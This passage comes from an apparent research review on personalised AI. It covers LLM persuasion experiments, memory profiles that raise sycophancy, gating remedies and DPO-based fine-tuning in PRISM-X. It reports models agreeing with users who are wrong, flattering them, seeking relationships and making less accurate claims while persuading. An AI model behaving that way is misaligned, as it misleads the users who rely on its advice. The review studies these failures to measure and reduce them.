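Most research on tailored arguments concerns politics and advertising. It usually measures opinions or intentions rather than decisions to follow advice, but it includes far more people than the experiments on reliance. In one of the best-known studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms.

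Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, without being told which, and argued for an assigned side. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

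Salvi and colleagues compared the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. With a personalised GPT-4 as the opponent, the odds were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human who had no personal details. This means that if one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was the personalised GPT-4 with this probability:

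1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, or 64.4 per cent

This comparison changes two things at once, since one opponent was an AI with personal details and the other a human without them. To isolate personalisation, GPT-4 with the details must be compared with GPT-4 without them. The plain GPT-4 had odds 21.9 per cent higher than the human opponent, so the personalised version's advantage over it was:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, or 48.7 per cent higher odds

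The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, corrected a calculation error and revised the value to p = 0.07. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 per cent lower odds to 127.6 per cent higher, so the experiment was too small to tell whether personalisation had no effect or a very large one. The correction does not change the advantage of the personalised GPT-4 over human opponents.

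Advertising experiments raise a similar problem. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In several, ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". More extraverted people tended to prefer the first. But as Matz and colleagues acknowledge, this could be because the matching advertisement attracts people or because the mismatched one puts them off.

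*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* uses a similar comparison for political advertisements on Facebook. It measures how far each advertisement was from its reader on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination:

mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

The z means that each score is measured in standard deviations from the average, which puts the two scores on the same scale. In samples of 440 and 804 people, readers rated advertisements as more persuasive when the mismatch was smaller. This comparison, too, is between better and worse matches and does not include a generic advertisement.

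Matz and colleagues compared personalised advertisements with generic ones only in their last experiment. ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each of 297 people, suited to the person's most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised version first said they would spend $117 more than those who saw the generic one first, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The experiment did not involve real spending. For Nike sneakers, personalisation did not significantly affect willingness to pay or the advertisement's ratings. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes.

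*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test, which found that personalisation had a small effect. The experiments covered 707 political issues and involved 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used personal information.

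The researchers tested three methods. The first added the participant's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's input. The second fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which included this kind of information and details such as age, education and party. The third used a separate reward model, given the same information, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions a further 0.43 percentage points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method in any of the studies added more than one point.

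The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so personalisation added about as much as one or two more claims. The extra claims were often less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

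### Why the persuasion studies seem to disagree

The findings conflict less when the comparison groups are the same. Salvi et al. and Hackenburg et al. both compared personalised with unpersonalised AI, and the estimate from Salvi et al. is so imprecise that the benefit of personalisation could be very small. Their headline figure of 81.2 per cent comes from a comparison between AI and human opponents.

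Yazan and colleagues describe two other cases in which personalisation may have received too much credit because there was no unpersonalised comparison. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 discuss a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, belief fell by about 21 per cent, and the effect persisted two months later. But all the persuasive conversations were personalised, so the study cannot show how much an unpersonalised argument would have reduced belief.

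Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on political persuasion. In the first three, the model always tailored its answers to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as its most effective strategy. In a fourth, they added a group that received non-personalised answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

The kind of tailoring may also matter. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz (2024) that personalisation should help only if it draws on something people care about. For example, a voter who rarely thinks about being 43 has no reason to be moved by arguments aimed at people in their forties. On this view, tailoring to personality or moral values should work better than tailoring to demographic details.

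This might explain why demographic tailoring does little, but it fits the results of Hackenburg and colleagues less well. Their models were given participants' own explanations of their opinions, which should reveal much of what the participants cared about, and the benefit was still small. However, the models did not tailor arguments to personality, and a political opinion may be harder to change than a plan for a weekend away.

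The difference between a conversation and a single message does not seem to settle the question either. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, raised the possibility that personalisation would help more in a conversation, where a model can respond to what people say. The later experiments tested personalisation in conversations and found the gain of 0.43 points. In any conversation, even a model with no profile of the user can tailor its reply to their last objection, which may leave less for a profile to add.

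*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation increases persuasion most, and by how much, rather than whether personalisation can increase it. A personalised system can do everything a generic one can and more, so in principle it can be at least as persuasive, provided it ignores personal information that doesn't help. But actual models follow instructions to use such information even when it doesn't help. In the StormShield experiment, telling the neutral assistant to mention people's backgrounds made it less persuasive.

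### Sharing the user's opinion or personality

An assistant's views and personality can also be tailored. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a proposal with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included space exploration, higher taxes for the rich and quotas for women in leadership. The researchers instructed the model, at random, to be extroverted or introverted and to support or oppose the proposal.

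Some participants happened to get a model that shared their opinion or personality and others did not, but the model never adapted to the user. This separates the effect of agreement from the effect of an assistant visibly changing its position to please the user. The design also meant that the experiment compared agreement with opposition and had no neutral model.

People rated models that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Each standard deviation of closer match in opinion predicted 0.22 standard deviations more trust. The equivalent figure for a match in personality was −0.07. Extroverts and introverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may have struggled to keep a conversation going.

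People found the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards the model's when it disagreed. This casts some doubt on the advertising studies, many of which rely on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message is. Someone may call an argument persuasive because they already believed its conclusion.

Some of the larger change may have been unrelated to the conversation. People who give a strong answer to a question often give a milder one when asked again, because answers fluctuate. This shift would look like persuasion if the model had opposed their view, and like resistance if it had agreed. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so they could not measure the shift and subtract it.

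### Which kinds of tailoring have raised reliance

Personalised framing has the weakest record. In the StormShield experiment, explaining the same arguments through a person's job or hobbies did not detectably change decisions. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study by Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) in which participants relied less on models that wrote in their sociolect, the variety of a language that a social group uses. Familiar framing or language may therefore fail to persuade people, or even make them rely on a model less.

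The evidence on shared opinion concerns trust rather than reliance, because Eder and colleagues gave participants no advice to accept or reject. Greater trust might lead people to follow an assistant's advice on other subjects, but the StormShield experiment shows that attitudes and decisions do not always change together. A match in personality did not increase trust.

In the essay experiment, building answers from the user's own material increased reliance. The experiment had 46 participants and an unusual setup in which users knew that the model could see only what they selected. The result is better evidence about tools that make people prepare material for an AI than about assistants that remember their users.

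Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) in which changing the content of explanations to match users' own decision criteria also increased agreement with AI advice, in two of three tasks. If Ruth cares most about her pension, an assistant using this method would explain its advice on leaving nursing in terms of her pension. An assistant that only adjusted the framing might compare her pension to a drip in a hospital ward, which would give her no further reason to accept the advice. Ruth could reasonably give more weight to an explanation that addresses her main concern. But if the advice is wrong, or the assistant leaves out a drawback she had not considered, the same explanation could make her more likely to overrely on the advice.

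## How stored profiles make models agree with their users

In the StormShield experiment, Yazan and colleagues fixed the arguments in advance and varied only their presentation. A stored profile can also change the advice itself. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question with and without information about the user and comparing the answers.

### One question, with and without a profile

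Suppose Ruth asks an assistant that has no information about her:

> I left before the end of my handover because the next nurse had already arrived. Was I wrong?

An assistant with a profile of her receives a longer input:

> The user is a nurse who works nights. She is exhausted, feels that her ward manager treats her unfairly, and takes pride in never letting colleagues down.
>
> I left before the end of my handover because the next nurse had already arrived. Was I wrong?

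A model might answer the first version by saying she should have stayed, because her colleague could have missed something about a patient. It might answer the second by saying she had already given the ward more than it deserved. These answers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. A language model picks each word using probabilities that depend on all the text in its input, so adding a profile changes the probability of an answer from P(answer given question) to P(answer given profile and question).

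Nothing in Ruth's profile affects the risk to patients. If the profile had mentioned a ward rule that lets nurses leave once their replacement arrives, a more favourable answer would have been correct. A different answer is therefore sycophantic only if the added information does not justify the difference.

Irrelevant details might sway a model partly because training rewards agreeable replies, and perhaps also because models give a lot of weight to stored information. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, examined attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. After adjusting for length, they found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. However, attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

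Almost all the evidence comes from models answering test questions, often about invented users. These tests can show that a profile makes a model's advice worse, but not that anyone follows it. Eder and colleagues found that people trust a model more when it shares their opinion, so agreement might increase reliance. But users might also notice the flattery and trust the assistant less.

### Two weeks of real conversations

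In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used two weeks of chat records from 38 students at US colleges. The students had taken their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave these records to several models and asked them new questions.

They distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery, such as telling Ruth she did nothing wrong when she did. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which a model can do without saying the user is right. For example, it might explain a health policy to Ruth only in the terms her political side would use.

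To test agreement, the researchers adapted ten dilemmas from a Reddit forum, all from posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a participant's full conversations, or with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o applied this rule, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of a sample of answers.

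| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

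These changes come from a regression on an outcome coded 0 or 1, so they are percentage points, although the paper prints them with a per cent sign. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rise of 45 points takes the rate from about 30 to about 75 per cent, a relative increase of 150 per cent. Strictly, the estimate applies to participants who were neither men nor liberals, since the regression has separate terms for men and liberals. None of those terms was statistically significant.

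Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers supplied unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

The study measured perspective sycophancy by asking participants to rate, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations had no significant effect on the average rating for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. The match was closer only when the model could work out the participant's politics. Participants whose views a model described very accurately rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than did participants whose views it could not infer. The researchers could not randomise how much people's conversations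 revealed, so other differences between participants may have contributed to this gap.

### Why a summary can do more harm than the full record

In three of the five models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise and the conversations did not.

The summarising may do damage too. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief and an assistant responds. They then asked a related question, supplying either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. Their measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without any history:

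sycophancy = answers that change to the user's error ÷ answers that were correct with no history

On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7 per cent with the full conversation. With notes from a memory system, it was 18.1 per cent for Zep, 34.3 per cent for MemOS and 41.2 per cent for Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to notes that record the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. If Ruth says a colleague deserves no help because he is lazy, and the assistant objects, the stored note may record only her opinion. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the original assistant had supported the user's view (43.7 per cent) or criticised it (42.1 per cent). When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent, presumably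 because the notes then included the admission.

The researchers also varied the notes and the surrounding prompt separately. Using extracted notes multiplied the sycophancy rate by an average of 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral ones. Using the memory system's prompt multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

Stored notes can also improve answers. On moral questions where the model had initially been wrong and the user's belief was correct, the notes corrected 72 to 87 per cent of the model's answers. The model was following the notes whether the user was right or wrong.

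### Fourteen models and the position of the profile

The Reddit dilemmas all involved a user at fault, so they could not show whether models also agreed more when agreement was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and labelled the claim in each one, for example as false or contested. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement only if it endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correcting.

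When a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The average rate without a profile was roughly 22 per cent, so this was a relative increase of about a third. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 14, so its rise here was no more than 21.4 points, and its 45-point rise on the Reddit dilemmas must be due in large part to that test's questions and instructions.

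The profile's effect shrank when a conversation of 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text, usually words or parts of words) separated the profile from the message. A conversation about maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on its own. Putting the profile before it added 3.87 points, for a net rise of 2.42. When the conversation came from the same invented user as the profile, the profile added only 1.82 points of a net 3.53-point rise.

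Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer two explanations: the profile may lose influence with distance, or the conversation may make it redundant. The technical conversation contained nothing about the user, so redundancy cannot explain the fall from 6.97 to 3.87 points, though it could explain the further fall to 1.82.

### Whether the content of the profile matters

The Meta researchers also gave models a profile of the wrong person. This barely changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, which suggests that models respond to what a profile contains.

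*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers repeated 1,000 questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, each with 20 different invented user profiles. For 57.8 per cent of the questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles triggered sycophancy. Only 5.5 per cent of the questions depended on a specific kind of user, with no more than a quarter of the profiles triggering it. The remaining 36.7 per cent fell in between.

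This implies that having a profile may affect a model's answers more than whom the profile describes. If so, removing a few sensitive details would do little to prevent sycophancy, because whatever remained could still trigger it. However, the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble, and some of these might have produced sycophantic answers without a profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, wrongly supported users in 67.5 per cent of Reddit disputes before it received any personal information.

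In a second test, Wang and colleagues changed the preference stated in each profile to the opposite option, and the answers switched sides in 94.8 per cent of cases. A profile may therefore make a model more likely to take a side, and the preference in it may determine which side the model takes.

This may also explain why the August result differs from the Meta one. Wang and colleagues put the user's preference in the profile, so almost any profile gave the model an opinion to agree with. In the Meta study, the doubtful claim was in the message itself, and a stranger's profile gave the model no further reason to agree with it. Neither study tested this explanation.

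The two studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues score answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less drift towards the user's preferences. GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 with no personal information, 72.9 with retrieved memories and 10.3 with a profile. Some of that drift may be adaptation that a user would welcome, whereas the Meta measure counts only agreement with claims that needed correcting. This may be one reason the August figures look so much worse.

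### Advisers and debaters

The effect of a profile also depends on what the model is doing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, March 2026) compared answers from nine models with and without a randomly chosen persona. The personas covered demographics, intelligence and personality, and the models had no instructions on how to use them. Another model judged each pair of answers, so a score of 50 per cent means the persona made no difference.

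When users asked for personal advice, personalisation made the models gentler in tone and more likely to question the user's assumptions. The judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 65.8 per cent of pairs and more hedged in 70.0 per cent, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8 per cent.

Kelley and Riedl treat this as greater independence, because the models used the persona to offer a different diagnosis. If Ruth asked how to make her manager listen, a model told that she was anxious might suggest that she was reading hostility into neutral remarks. This suggestion would challenge her view but could still be wrong or patronising. Kelley and Riedl did not assess whether the new diagnoses were better.

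In debates, where the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had defended, the judge rated the personalised answer as more open to the user's position in 70.4 per cent of pairs. In a further test of one model, Qwen3 235B, basic demographic details raised openness to a user who disagreed almost as much as a full persona did. Adding neutral text had no effect, so the increase was not due to the longer input alone.

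When two copies of Qwen3 argued for ten rounds, telling the defending model about its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. It abandoned its position more often when the opponent also used invented personal experience in its arguments. On factual exam questions, personas had no systematic effect on sycophancy.

Kelley and Riedl also tested models on Reddit disputes in which the user was at fault, and found that personas did not change how the models assigned responsibility. Jain and colleagues found large increases in agreement with the user on similar material. Kelley and Riedl's personas contained no record of the user's own conversations, and their models were not instructed to personalise. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

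### Personalising without mirroring

Jain and colleagues argue that a model can take account of someone's self-image and still offer criticism, or recognise their politics and still present other views. The model in the DeepMind trial could, for example, suggest the library to a user who likes quiet, which personalises the advice without agreeing with an opinion. Akbulut and colleagues also told the model to introduce a new perspective if the user seemed to be running out of things to say.

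In the library example, the profile affects which place the model suggests, but not its judgement of whether the user is right. *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, a position paper by Tolety, Mika and colleagues that reports no experiments, makes a similar distinction by type of question. It argues that when a question has a verifiable answer, personalisation should change only the style of the response. It considers the risk of sycophancy greater for ambiguous questions, where a model can emphasise whatever suits the user, and greatest for subjective ones, which have no agreed answer to check against.

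Some results suggest that models can receive personal information without becoming more sycophantic. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly on the Reddit dilemmas, and Claude 4.6 Opus rose by only 0.3 points in the Meta study. But a model that ignored its profile would produce the same results. To show that personalisation can work without mirroring the user, a study must also show that the model uses the information well.

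Hu and colleagues' benchmark tests for three kinds of excessive personalisation: irrelevant references to the user, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent relative to the same models without it. On a separate test of how well GPT-4o-mini recalled and applied information about users, the memory system MemOS scored 77.9, simple retrieval of past text 48.7 and Mem0 only 6.1. Both MemOS and Mem0 produced more excessive personalisation than simple retrieval, so overuse of personal details is not simply a result of good recall.

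Excessive personalisation is sometimes merely distracting. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics because of his old job. A less visible failure is leaving out options. The same researchers listed the options that would be useful to each user and measured how many the model mentioned:

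useful-item recall = useful options mentioned ÷ all useful options

GPT-5.4's recall was 87.4 per cent without a profile and 34.2 per cent with one. If Ruth's assistant assumes that a tired nurse wants less responsibility, it may never mention a senior post with daytime hours. She could follow its advice carefully without knowing that it had left out this option.

Profiles also seem most useful early in a conversation. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised conversations, found that their value falls as the conversation reveals more about what the user wants. An evaluator who had not seen the user's profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. When shown the true profile, the evaluator still preferred the unpersonalised answer in 54.8 per cent.

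### Withholding profiles and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove the stored information. *PersistBench* (2026) did this for five models on 200 questions designed to test sycophancy, and the failure rate fell substantially in all of them, to an average of about 30 per cent. The model that judged the answers could see the memories, so it may have counted some answers as failures because they happened to match them.

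Removing all memories also removes their benefits, so some researchers have tried gating, in which software filters the memories before they reach the model. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on four small open models. A separate model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and labels the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether to keep the memory, drop it or rewrite it with a warning, such as a note that it records the user's belief and not an established fact.

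The researchers tested the gate on *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which includes questions where a model should ignore memories and questions where it should use them. On factual questions, the gate reduced sycophancy in all four models, significantly so in 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.99 per cent accuracy across the benchmark with the gate and 13.51 per cent when the software dropped every memory. The second figure is low partly because some tasks require the memories.

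The gate was much less effective when a memory conflicted with evidence supplied alongside the question. In three of the four models, sycophancy on these tasks stayed at 80 per cent or more. The gate was also not clearly better than rewriting every memory with a warning, because the result depended on the model and the judge.

Another approach is to have the model check whether it needs the personal information before it answers. Wang and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated irrelevant references in some models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. It was less effective against sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's resistance score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 without personal information. Hu and colleagues found that similar checks improved scores on their benchmark by up to 20 per cent, but the methods with the largest gains often made models worse at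 using memories when they should.

Changing what a memory system stores could prevent some sycophancy before any gate is needed. Bensal and colleagues changed a system to also store the assistant's side of the conversation, or to store a summary of the exchange instead of isolated claims. Both changes reduced sycophancy, and the system still recalled facts about as well.

Gating is easiest when a question is clearly factual or clearly personal. Ruth's question about whether to resign has factual and personal parts. Her feelings about her manager do not affect her notice period or the cost of training, but they might affect whether she would be happier as a teacher. The gate tested by Sharma and colleagues gives each question a single label, so it cannot withhold her grievances from the factual part of the answer while supplying them for the personal part.

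## Fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences

Preference fine-tuning leaves no profile text for a gate to hold back. The most detailed evidence from real users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that compared a model fine-tuned on each participant's own choices with one fine-tuned on everybody's. Its team overlaps with the one that ran the four-week trial of friendly models.

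### How direct preference optimisation works

Both models were fine-tuned with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. Each training example contains a question, the answer a person chose and the answer they rejected. For example, Ruth might ask about her handover again and pick a reassuring answer over a critical one.

Older methods take two stages to learn from such choices. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The reward model assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer:

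probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The logistic function, σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. When a language model strikes the best balance between high scores and little drift, the score of each answer equals β × log(P′ ÷ P), plus a term that depends only on the question. As in the formula for the steering vector, P and P′ are the answer's probabilities before and after training, and β limits how far the model drifts. Both answers respond to the same question, so the extra term cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves a quantity called the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

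loss = −log σ(β × [log(P′ chosen ÷ P chosen) − log(P′ rejected ÷ P rejected)])

PRISM-X uses β = 0.5. Before training, P′ equals P for both answers, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then triples the probability of the reassuring answer and cuts that of the critical one to a third, the bracket becomes log 3 − log ⅓, or 2.20, and multiplying by β gives 1.10. Since σ(1.10) is 0.75, the implied probability that Ruth prefers reassurance is now 75 per cent, and the loss has fallen to 0.29. The training push from this pair is also half as strong as at the start, because it is proportional to the implied probability that she prefers the critical answer, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

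The formula does not include Ruth's reason for choosing an answer, so her choice has the same effect on the model whether she preferred the answer because it was more accurate, longer or kinder.

### Adding a representation of each user

A model trained on pooled choices tends to learn what the majority likes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version of DPO, called P-DPO, in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It keeps one shared language model and gives each user an embedding, a set of numbers that the software places before the question, where words would normally go. The numbers do not correspond to any words, so users could not read their own embeddings.

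In PRISM-X, each embedding took up the space of ten tokens and was a mixture of ten shared components:

user's embedding = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

Everyone shares the components V, and only the weights w differ from person to person. Training adjusts the weights, the components and the language model together, using two versions of the DPO loss:

P-DPO loss = α × (loss with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic embedding)

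PRISM-X sets α to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. The generic part captures what users have in common and lets the model answer new users. The procedure is meant to produce answers the user would choose, whereas the personal models Gwern proposes would emulate the user.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data so that seven of ten people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. An empty summary fully satisfies a preference for shorter summaries, but it is useless. Fine-tuning can therefore produce outputs far more extreme than any the person chose.

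### What 530 returning participants preferred

The training data came from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people talked to various models and rated the models' answers. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of these people again. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, but 92 per cent agreed that their written description of how AI should behave still represented their preferences.

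Each participant compared four models:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model fine-tuned with DPO on the pooled PRISM data;
- the same model fine-tuned with P-DPO, using the participant's own embedding;
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received either the participant's demographic details or a fuller profile in its input.

Participants wrote an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. The models had anonymous labels, which were reassigned each time, and appeared in random positions on the screen.

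| Outcome | Generic | Profile in the input | Fine-tuned on pooled data | Fine-tuned with individual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening answer | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | 0 | −3.61 | +4.33 | +5.78 |
| Hypothetical weekly price, relative to generic | $0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

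Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic model and the one with a profile. Pooled data accounted for three-quarters of the individually tuned model's advantage in ratings. Individual data added a further 1.46 points out of 100 to ratings (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests) but made no detectable difference to which model people ranked first (p = 0.31).

Answer length explains part of these results. The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the models with a profile. After adjusting for length, the profile no longer reduced a model's odds of ranking first. The fine-tuned models still received higher ratings, but their advantage shrank to 2.54 points with pooled data and 3.26 with individual data.

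Kirk and colleagues take the second of these figures as a sign that individual tuning offers more than longer text. But that figure compares the individually tuned model with the generic one, and most of the difference could come from fine-tuning of any kind. After adjusting for length, both fine-tuned models had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of ranking first.

The poor result for profiles may not apply to products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and unoptimised prompts, and expect prompting to work better in the most capable models.

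### When individual data might matter more

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model already suited most participants, because people from many countries shared more preferences than expected. Pooled training can also fit the style of an answer to the question. For example, if people who ask about grief tend to prefer gentle answers, the model can learn to answer those questions gently without data on the individual user. There was also little data on each person, with an average of about 46 ratings in the original dataset.

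The benefit of personalisation also depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning preferences on three datasets. Most methods performed about equally on the dataset where people largely agreed about which summary was better. Personalisation helped most on an artificial dataset built from directly opposed preferences. In another artificial dataset, one simulated user sided with the majority only 33 per cent of the time, and a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences failed to capture that user's. A small average gain in PRISM-X could likewise hide a large gain for a few people with unusual tastes.

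Two smaller tests with real people found wider margins. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) personalised answers for 28 volunteers after learning their preferences from 15 choices each. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's in 67 per cent of comparisons, but the study did not compare it with an answer tuned to the average volunteer. In a preliminary human test in *FSPO* (2025), the personalised model had a 72 per cent win rate over a model trained on diverse viewpoints. The comparison model had learned by imitating example answers instead of by comparing pairs, so the training method may explain some of the gap.

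### Fine-tuning amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity, meaning concrete and tailored answers. They scored 0.11 points lower on being opinionated. Average sycophancy was still low. The individually tuned model had the highest average of the four models, at 3.09.

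Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking. After adjusting for length and the other traits, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.25 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11. Multiplying these figures by how much fine-tuning changed each trait gives a rough estimate of the trait's contribution to ratings: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, since the study did not vary the traits separately, but they suggest that people liked the fine-tuned models more for being specific than for being flattering.

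The analysis grouped the two fine-tuned models together, so it shows that training on people's choices increased sycophancy, but not whether training on one person's choices increased it further.

Participants also found personalisation based on explicit ratings or stated preferences more acceptable (an average of 74.2 out of 100) than methods that infer things from chat history, demographics or psychological traits (52.5). Users can therefore approve of how a model learns even when their own feedback trains it to flatter them.

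### What simulated users got wrong

Developers often test personalisation on simulated users because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the participant's demographics and written descriptions of their values and preferences.

The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the real users, but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. When they held their own conversations, their favourite model matched the real person's in 32.3 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When they read the person's actual conversations, the figure rose to 40.1 per cent, but they then preferred the pooled model to the individually tuned one. By comparison, real people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time.

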